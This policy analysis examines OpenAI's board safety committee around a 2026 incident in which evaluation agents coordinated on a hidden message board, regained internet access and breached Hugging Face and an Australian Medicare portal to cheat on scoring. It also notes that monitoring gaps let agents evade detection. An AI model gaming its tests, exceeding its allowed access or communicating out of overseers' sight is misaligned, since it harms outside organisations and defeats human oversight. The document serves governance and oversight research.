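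The committee probably had its best chance to prevent the breach when OpenAI restarted the tests. OpenAI knew by then that its research environment had suffered a serious compromise and had to decide whether the repairs were good enough. Resuming the tests looks like a company action on safety and security, which the committee's approval right covers. The committee could have withheld its consent until staff explained why the agents had behaved this way and whether they might do it again. There is no public sign that anyone asked for its consent or told it about the compromise.

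A briefing might not have told the committee what it needed to know. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. If a director had asked those leaders whether agents had coordinated like this before, they could have given the wrong answer in good faith.

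Rebuilding the service had also erased the message board as a side effect. By July 8, agents had created a new board and regained internet access.

### The breach and the week that followed

Between July 10 and July 13, the agents used login details they had found online to get into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test. They ran code on its servers, took internal credentials and copied private code.

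METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task, but then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. OpenAI found that many agents already had the required answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed OpenAI's scoring system would reject that answer.

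OpenAI could not have told the committee about the breach while it was happening, because the company didn't know about it. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may somewhat overstate how well the July monitors would have done, since OpenAI has improved them with hindsight.

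The committee could have ordered monitoring of every test of a capable model, even without knowing about any suspicious messages, and this could have made a large difference. Executives might have objected to the extra computing power required, which OpenAI now estimates at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use, though this varies considerably between tasks.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to check whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems started a new investigation. Staff connected OpenAI's agents to the breach on July 20, a week after the main attack ended. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

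### The committee's role in the investigation

In that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) publicly mentioned the committee's involvement for the first time, writing that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their impact. OpenAI had linked its models to the breach only a day earlier, so the briefings could barely have begun unless they had started for another reason.

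On July 24, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Four days later, OpenAI promised to discuss the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group under its Preparedness Framework.

Briefings give the committee a right to be informed. Overseeing the review could mean much more, such as choosing the investigators, deciding which questions they must answer, or rejecting a weak draft. OpenAI hasn't said which of these the committee did. The 38-page technical report mentions the committee only in a closing paragraph about governance. OpenAI wrote there that the investigation and repairs had "been subject to review" through its safety governance processes, but gave no example of a question the committee had asked or a change it had required. Elsewhere in the report,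 OpenAI describes the response teams as reporting regularly to executive leadership.

The outside investigation doesn't settle the matter either, because it studied the agents' conduct, not how managers or directors made decisions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The full report covers June 26 to July 13, while Greenblatt's summary gives July 7 to 13 as the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. Neither period includes the May warnings. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it, which makes the report more credible on the questions it covers.

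OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had responded to the early signs. That review could be more informative about the committee than either report, if OpenAI publishes it and includes what directors knew.

The committee does not appear to have published its own account of the incidents. Kolter had not commented publicly on them by September, according to a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety. Christiano, who joined the committee that month, wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took these issues. His impression carries some weight because he had met them, but he gave no details of what they had done in July.

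### The training pauses

After the breach, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with internet access. By July 25, it had halted all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed this on August 18, along with a longer delay to its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Part of the reason was that Astra, a model not involved in the Hugging Face breach, might be rated Critical. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's cyber abilities.

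Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing development means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether it does so by choice or because it has to. OpenAI presented these pauses as its own choice and did not mention the committee in its August 18 announcement. The committee may still have asked for them privately, or made clear that it would object if training continued.

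On August 26, OpenAI wrote that its largest training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. It restarted the run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. By then the committee had been briefed on the incident and was supposed to be overseeing the review, so it almost certainly knew the risks. The restart was also a deliberate decision that directors had time to consider. If the committee's approval right covers training at all, it should have covered this restart. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee approved it, or whether anyone asked the committee to.

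### The Medicare breach and unmonitored training

The incidents affected Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as well as Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

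There is no public evidence that OpenAI told its board about the Medicare breach before it told Australia. If staff knew about the breach in June, the committee could have required them to notify the government, and directors would have had another reason to question the July restart. If staff found out much later, the delay in telling Australia was mostly a failure of detection.

In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described another weakness. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when their review began.

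That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that, before the Hugging Face incident, it had monitored "many of our frontier RL training runs". The two accounts may refer to different monitoring systems or different runs. But directors who relied on the company's general description could easily have thought monitoring covered more than it did. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. No public account shows whether the committee knew about the gap before METR found it or asked for the change.

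The committee may also have lost some useful sources of information. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on it.

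Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies to defend their conduct. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators continuing access. This is only their side, and OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss them.

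Their letter also contains some evidence in the board's favour. They wrote that Balesni had discussed efforts to keep AI models monitorable with board members and senior executives. At least some directors were therefore talking about monitoring with someone who worked on it, though the writers didn't name them or say whether they sat on the committee. The committee is not known to have replied publicly to the letter. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the fear that it would stop working with METR seems not to have come true.

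### Can a board committee be blamed for a failed sandbox?

Not For Private Gain says it doesn't know what role OpenAI's committee played in the Hugging Face breach, but considers the breach a sign that the nonprofit may not be overseeing the company as independently as the attorneys general intended. It argues that the details OpenAI released strongly suggest the breach was foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

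In the committee's defense, a board committee supervises processes rather than daily operations. The California memorandum gives it oversight of "processes and practices", and Christiano describes its role as overseeing risk management. Directors can't check every alert or approve every experiment. If they tried, staff might wait for permission during an emergency instead of shutting something down.

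The reply is convincing about the June 27 judgment and most of what happened during the attack. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, though it describes OpenAI's incident as the most serious. A different type of board might not have prevented the OpenAI incident.

But many of OpenAI's failures were failures of process. The company did not run its monitors on a dangerous category of test, one group of staff did not pass on what another needed to know, and the rules on stopping and restarting tests needed to be clearer. A committee that supervises processes could reasonably have asked about all of this before July. In March, OpenAI had published a post about monitoring its internal coding agents, which should have prompted directors to ask which agents it was not monitoring.

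Under this defence, the committee is not responsible for spotting individual warnings, but is more responsible for the gaps in monitoring and escalation. Those gaps remained in July, and that part of the criticism is well supported. The directors were not necessarily careless, since they might have asked the right questions and received inaccurate answers, or ordered improvements that engineers had not finished.

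There is also too little evidence to support OpenAI's description of the committee as providing "independent Board-level oversight". Briefings after the breach show that management kept directors informed, but not that the directors influenced the response. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it informed the committee about each incident and what the committee did in response. The most useful records would cover the six weeks between May 26, when agents first used the shared service to reach the internet, and the restart on July 7.

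## What have board safety committees achieved in other industries?

OpenAI's committee was formed in 2024 and has published almost nothing about its work. Boards at food companies, aircraft makers, oil companies and banks have overseen dangerous activities for much longer, and judges, accident investigators and economists have studied how well they did it. Their findings suggest that having a committee makes little difference on its own, and that what the directors hear and whether they understand it matter more.

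### The Caremark duty

Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about their company's central risks, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company's payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Courts treat a breach as bad faith, so directors can owe damages personally. Carelessness alone isn't a breach, and for more than twenty years after the case, stockholders rarely got such a claim past its first stage.

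The case that did most to change this concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. A listeria outbreak caused by its products made many people ill, killed three and led the company to recall everything it sold (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). A stockholder sued the directors. The lower court dismissed the suit because Blue Bell had safety controls, and it thought the stockholder was really complaining that they hadn't worked.

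The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* in June 2019. Blue Bell's managers had food safety rules, and government inspectors visited its plants, but the directors had no system of their own for monitoring food safety. According to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, the board set aside no regular time to discuss it, and managers were not required to pass on bad test results. Managers had received some alarming results before the outbreak, but the board's minutes contained no evidence that directors had heard about them. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

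The court also disagreed with the lower court about one director's independence. He was a retired Blue Bell executive who owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped to get a college building named after him. The court doubted that he could decide impartially whether the company should sue the chief executive. An independence test that covers only current jobs and contracts could easily miss such ties.

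Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) report that by 2021 Delaware judges had allowed several such claims to go ahead after product-safety disasters, including in *Boeing*. A court would probably regard the safety of frontier models as central to OpenAI's or Anthropic's business, regardless of the special duties that OpenAI's directors have.

But the Caremark duty mainly requires directors to try to oversee the company. A board that creates a safety committee, gives it a schedule and reads its papers has probably met the duty, even if the committee achieves little. The law therefore gives directors a strong reason to have a committee, but much less reason to make it effective. It also does little for victims, because stockholders bring Caremark suits on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

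### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety at the time. Stockholders later alleged that the audit committee, which was responsible for risk, focused on financial risks, and that the board did not regularly discuss safety and had no reliable way of learning about employees' complaints. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

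In September 2021 a Delaware judge let the claims against the directors continue. According to JD Supra, she concluded that the stockholders had successfully alleged that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. She had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and the case never went to trial because the two sides settled that November for $237.5 million.

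The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing. The settlement was very large for this type of case, but only about 1 percent of the roughly $20 billion that the grounding of the 737 MAX cost the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson employees could take concerns to.

Boeing's board set up a temporary safety committee in April 2019 and a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August, under Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral. Boeing's engineers had reported to the heads of the businesses that built and sold the aircraft. The temporary committee's review led the board to recommend that engineers report to the chief engineer instead, and Boeing agreed. This change probably mattered more than the existence of either committee, because an engineer who wanted to delay an aircraft no longer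 had to persuade a boss whose job was to deliver it.

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX minutes after it took off from Portland. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the hole were empty. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Boeing factory workers had removed the panel so that others could repair some rivets, but nobody recorded the removal, so nobody checked the bolts afterwards. The investigators blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff. They also criticised the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, for failing to deal with repeated problems of the same kind.

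In the committee's defence, the door plug failure was very different from the crashes, which resulted from a flawed design and from what Boeing told pilots about it. The committee may have improved both. But it was responsible for the safety of Boeing's aircraft, not just their software, and had been in place for more than four years when the plug failed. Directors can reasonably ask about process problems, such as repeated failures to record removed parts, without inspecting each aircraft.

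There is also evidence that Boeing's directors were still out of touch with factory workers. In February 2024, experts reviewing the company's safety culture at Congress's request reported a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff. They had started work a year before the door plug failure, so their finding was not just a reaction to it.

After the accident, the regulator grounded similar aircraft and stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production. Boeing's committee could have pressed for slower production earlier, but there is no public evidence that it did. At most, outsiders can credit the committee with giving the board regular information about safety and directors who understood the subject.

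### BP, Transocean and Pike River

BP had a board safety committee before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, and had strengthened it after a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, investigated BP's refineries after the explosion and found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's safety systems worked and how well the company believed they worked. The directors had monitored safety but relied on what managers presented to them.

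The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, recommended in 2007 that BP put an independent director with experience of refineries and process safety on the committee. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and major leaks, as opposed to falls and other injuries to individual workers. BP instead widened the committee's role, hired an outside expert to advise the board for five years, and began compiling safety data for directors in a document called the Orange Book.

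The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) examines the role of BP's board safety committee before the blowout of April 20, 2010, which killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The committee received quarterly reports with data from the Orange Book, which the investigators considered limited. None of its independent members had a professional background in offshore drilling, and BP had still not appointed the kind of director the agency had recommended. The investigators thought that directors without the right experience would have had trouble noticing what was missing from the data and might have had to rely on a BP employee to tell them.

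BP reported to its shareholders 0.34 recordable injuries per unit of working time in 2009, down from 0.43 the year before. This was good news for workers and could reassure shareholders, but the injury rate was a poor measure of blowout risk. Better indicators would have been how often fluid or gas surged into wells, how quickly crews responded, and how many inspections were overdue. BP published none of these. The committee's own reports contained more than the published ones, but they had some of the same weakness.

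BP's general progress reports could mislead in a similar way. By the end of 2009, 47 of its 54 exploration and production sites had moved to a new safety management system. A director who read that could have felt reassured without learning that BP had not properly applied the related safety practices at Macondo and had not used its process for assessing major accident risks on the well.

The committee's record at the Texas City refinery is harder to excuse. The explosion there had led BP to strengthen the committee, but when government inspectors returned in 2009, four years after the explosion, they found 439 violations that they classed as wilful. In August 2010, BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for failing to fix hazards at the refinery. Directors in London could hardly have supervised a pressure test on one rig in the Gulf of Mexico, but they could have insisted on proof of repairs at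 Texas City.

It is uncertain whether an expert director would have prevented the blowout, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board says only that the question is legitimate. Such a director would have been more likely to ask for better indicators, and might also have questioned BP managers' performance contracts, which rewarded drilling speed more than safety.

Transocean, which owned the rig, also had a board committee for health, safety and the environment. It met once in 2010, the year the rig sank, while the audit committee met 17 times. Transocean based 20 percent of its bonus formula on safety, which it measured mostly by injuries and dropped objects. By those measures, 2010 was the company's best year ever for safety, and it awarded bonuses accordingly. The pay committee set the formula, but a safety committee that met more often might have objected. Transocean later changed the formula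 to include process safety.

New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, where a methane explosion killed 29 men in November 2010, is an even clearer case of a largely inactive committee. Neither of the two members of the board's safety committee had experience of underground coal mining. The committee was supposed to meet at least every six months but had not met for 13 months. Nobody had specifically asked it to look at catastrophic risks. An insurance survey had warned of the risk of a methane explosion, but the board never learned of the results and relied on management's assurance that methane was more of a nuisance than a serious problem.

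### Evidence from banks

These cases are biased towards failure because investigators study companies after an accident. A committee that prevented a disaster at another oil company would not have prompted an official inquiry, so the cases can show how committees fail but not how often they work. Research on banks partly avoids this problem because it compares many institutions, including those that came through a crisis well.

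Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used the companies' annual filings to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index combines the standing of the risk managers, such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives, with the quality of the board's oversight, so it does not isolate the effect of a committee.

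The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a given year, which is about 12 or 13 days. A bank whose shares fell by an average of 6 percent on those days would have a tail risk of 6 percent.

Banks with stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better stock returns. From 1995 to 2010, stronger risk management in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

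Cautious banks may choose stronger controls, so their smaller losses may not be due to the controls. Suppose controls have no effect, and cautious banks lose 4 percent on their worst days while reckless ones lose 6 percent. If only the cautious banks adopt strong controls, banks with strong controls will still lose a third less than the others.

Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of this problem. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and affects both its investments and its controls.

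They dealt with part of the problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which rules out lasting differences in caution between banks as the explanation. But a bank that becomes more cautious might cut its risks and strengthen its controls at the same time. They ran further statistical tests, which suggested that such changes don't explain the whole result, but still concluded that the two explanations are very difficult to separate. Their study is good evidence that banks with strong risk management are safer, and moderate evidence that the risk management makes them safer.

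The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides another test because it required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. (Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018.) Most of the banks covered by the rule already had one (Stulz, 2021, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*). The others had to create one, so their caution can't explain why they did.

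In the finished study, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) found that risk did not fall at banks that the law forced to create a committee. Banks that had chosen to have one before the law took effect had lower risk, especially if the committee's members knew more about risk. The simplest explanation is that a committee helps when the board wants it to, but the voluntary committees may instead have had no effect, and only cautious banks created them. The banks forced to create one may also have had little to gain, for instance because the full board was already overseeing risk well.

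Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 banks' risk committees and concluded that the committees actively monitored management rather than merely approving its proposals, though tasks required by regulators limited how much they could do so. The chairs were describing their own work, as Zico Kolter was when he testified about OpenAI's committee, so their accounts are probably too favourable.

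The bank results give reason to doubt that a law requiring every frontier AI developer to have a safety committee would achieve much by itself. They give less reason to doubt OpenAI's committee, which the company created before the attorneys general made it part of a binding agreement.

### Reporting lines and technical knowledge

Important warnings existed before the disasters at Blue Bell and Pike River. Blue Bell's managers had the test results, and an insurer had surveyed the Pike River mine. The directors of both companies had the authority to act on these warnings, but nobody brought them to either board. Much the same happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

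A committee therefore needs a source of information other than the executives whose schedule is at stake. Boeing helped create one inside the company by having engineers report to the chief engineer, though the chief engineer still reported to the chief executive. The bank studies also support this, since the index associated with lower risk partly measured how much standing the risk managers had.

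Independent technical staff could also help directors recognise a bad indicator. BP's committee had plenty of numbers, and more of the same would not have helped. At an AI developer, the equivalent of an injury rate might be the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. That share is useful to know, but a model could refuse nearly all such requests and still break out of its sandbox when an engineer gives it a difficult task.

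It is less clear whether committee members need this knowledge themselves. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more independent directors from the financial industry tended to have weaker risk management departments, which suggests that expert directors and strong risk departments can partly replace each other. OpenAI's committee has two machine learning researchers but no known staff of its own. BP's board had a hired expert but no independent director with the right background, and the expert was evidently not enough.

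### Where the comparison with AI fails

Banks and oil companies have measures of risk that most people in their industries accept, although they sometimes choose the wrong ones. A bank can estimate its losses from decades of market prices, and a drilling company can count surges in its wells. Even BP's flawed figures are better than any that OpenAI's directors have for judging whether the company is getting safer. AI developers mostly test models against thresholds they wrote themselves, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The agent incidents of 2026 could provide something like a count of near misses, but developers have not agreed on how to count them.

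AI developers also release products much faster. Boeing takes years to design an aircraft, and a refinery changes slowly enough that directors who meet every quarter can follow the repairs. OpenAI made at least eleven major releases in about a year and a half. An AI developer's committee that learned the right lesson from one model might have only weeks to apply it to the next.

Committees in the other industries also work alongside experienced regulators. US bank supervisors can examine a bank's books, and aviation officials can ground an aircraft the same day. American AI developers face no regulator with comparable experience, so their committees have less outside help.

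This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because experienced regulators missed much of what went wrong in these cases. Six years after Deepwater Horizon, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) warned that new rules still did not give the offshore regulator enough power to oversee companies' efforts to prevent another disaster.

The lack of official accident investigators for AI may matter more. Outsiders know what BP's committee received, and what its members lacked, because federal investigators studied the company's board in addition to the oil well. Nobody has studied OpenAI's board in this way since the Hugging Face breach, and the United States appears to have no agency with an established role in doing so after an AI accident.

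OpenAI's committee has an approval right, its one clear advantage over these earlier committees. The committees at Boeing and BP mainly monitored management, and there is no sign that an aircraft delivery or a new well needed their consent. A similar right might have led BP's directors to ask more about Macondo. It would have helped Pike River's directors much less, because they could have approved the mine's plans without learning about the insurance survey.

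## What would make such a committee more effective?

OpenAI's committee can already refuse a release, so more formal power over launches would add little. Most proposals would give its members better information and more help, or let outsiders see what they do. A more radical proposal would take release decisions away from companies altogether.

### An internal auditor who answers to directors

Schuett wants internal auditors to give part-time directors a source of information other than the executives. The chief risk officer would tell directors how large a risk is, and the chief auditor would tell them how much to trust that assessment.

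An auditor would examine how staff test a model as well as the results. Schuett lists several ways tests can mislead. Developers may not test for a particular ability, and a laboratory result may not hold in the real world. The people who build a model often test it too, and they have reasons to play down bad results. Most tests also show what a model does without showing why, so a model that deceives its testers could pass. An auditor could question the choice of tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and hire outside hackers to attack the company's security. It could also interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework.

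Before the Hugging Face breach, an auditor could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring by comparing a list of all tests on capable models with a list of the monitored tests, without having to understand what the agents were writing to each other.

Schuett also says that audits annoy busy people and slow them down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that took further weeks or months to fix. He adds that a delay can be good for the company, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But OpenAI now makes a major release every month or two, so a three-month audit of one model would come too late. Auditors would do better to examine the procedures that staff use for every model.

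Executives can also capture an audit team through informal influence. A committee could make this harder by appointing the chief auditor and setting the auditor's pay, though the team would still work every day among the people it audits, so Schuett also wants outside auditors and testers.

The last drawback is that an audit's quality depends on the auditors, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. Nobody has yet worked out a standard method for auditing a frontier developer.

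### A direct line for employees

Schuett suggests the auditors could also receive reports from worried employees. He imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, while the head of research wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who don't answer to the head of research and could take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer could show them secrets that would be dangerous to publish. Schuett acknowledges this is not a typical job for auditors.

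A reporting channel only helps when someone realises there is something to report. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May would hardly have thought to report them on a misconduct form. A useful channel would also accept small, uncertain observations. Someone who received a report about a message board in May and another about strange network traffic in June might have connected them.

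Employees also have to believe that the channel is safe to use, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October may have made that harder to believe. The committee could help by reviewing the dismissal of anyone who had recently reported a safety problem to it.

### Staff, money and lawyers

More information is not much use to directors who have no time to read it, and OpenAI's committee has no known staff of its own. Not For Private Gain recommends that OpenAI disclose the money, people and access to technology it gives the committee, with specific numbers that outsiders can track from year to year. It also recommends that the Foundation appoint an independent chief executive with expertise in both overseeing the company and philanthropy.

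The committee would need to know its budget before a dispute arises, because the Foundation's full board decides what support is reasonable. If the committee had to ask for money during a dispute, it could be asking the people it disagreed with.

Independent lawyers would help a committee with disputes over what the rules mean, such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. A committee checking the company's reading of its own framework would need advice from someone who didn't also have to defend the company.

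Lawyers could also advise members on when to stay out of a decision. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, committee member Adam D'Angelo personally holds equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements with the attorneys general. Cerebras makes AI chips, and a long pause in training could reduce OpenAI's need for them. It is not publicly known whether D'Angelo has ever stepped aside from a decision because of this stake.

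### A published charter and a record of decisions

OpenAI could fix part of the secrecy problem quickly by publishing the written consent that defines the committee's powers. Alphabet already publishes its risk committee's charter, with no obvious harm.

The company could also use the annual mission report that it owes the public. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the first report. Half of them concern the committee directly: which decisions count as "safety and security", when the committee has used its authority, what resources it has, and how it learned of incidents. The others are:

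- how directors who sit on both boards handle their divided loyalties, including examples of actual conflicts
- how OpenAI would carry out the promise in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first
- whether the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract would survive a stock market listing
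- which company directors count as independent, and by what standard

OpenAI must report annually, and its restructuring closed in late October 2025, but the first report does not appear to be public as of early December 2026. It may be only a few weeks late, and nothing yet shows how OpenAI will describe the committee.

OpenAI could let the committee write its own part of the mission report. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a possible model, since it ends with two pages of commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A few pages by Zico Kolter and his colleagues about the two formal delays would be more useful than a general assurance from management.

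The committee could keep full minutes for the attorneys general and, once a delayed model is released, publish a short note on the delay. Directors might write less candidly if the full minutes were public. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Investigators would learn much more from minutes written at the time than from later recollections.

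### What the law already requires

None of the three main laws and codes requires a board safety committee. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Its safety and security chapter asks developers to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company. A developer can meet the oversight requirement by assigning oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The chapter also asks for someone to give the board assurance that the company's risk management works, which is what Schuett's auditors would do. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

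Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A signatory could also choose an independent council instead of a board committee. Even so, the code is the only one of the three that deals in any detail with who should oversee whom.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, enacted in 2025, requires a large developer to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it follows its safety framework, but leaves the design of those practices to the company. The developer must also let staff who work on the most serious risks report dangers anonymously, update them monthly on its response, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. This gives directors information that managers can't simply withhold, though three months is a long wait when agents can go from a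 first message to a break-in within two.

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, after the Hugging Face breach to ask for stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits.

The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish a safety framework, including their governance practices, and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It doesn't require a board committee either.

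Lawmakers could easily require such a committee, but US banks that the law forced to create risk committees did not become safer. A rule about what information directors must receive, and how soon, would probably achieve more.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since autumn 2026, both companies have let outside evaluators work in their offices. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of these evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

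| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Route to directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff on site, with internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; the scope is in dispute | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Can go to the committee, which also receives the full findings |
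| METR at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run | Publishes independently; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, but mainly advises OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish than METR. METR's terms with Anthropic have improved since Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report for METR. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it did not veto or redact anything.

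Evaluators with deeper access have already disagreed in part with a developer. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Directors would want to know this, because it suggests the company's own warning system might react too late.

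Redactions are a good reason to let evaluators report to directors, who can read the full version of a report without making it public. A British House of Commons committee asked about Anthropic's redactions in METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to supply the full version because the missing information could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

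Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has such an arrangement with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI's safety committee will receive the lab's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree over access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to executives and the committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. As far as outsiders know, this is the first time the committee has had a written promise of information from people who don't work for OpenAI.

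The arrangement has limits. Transluce's pilot began only in December, covers OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training, and lets OpenAI approve the evaluators. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "oversight and dispute resolution" in the programme's protocol, so the other three assessors may have a similar route to the committee.

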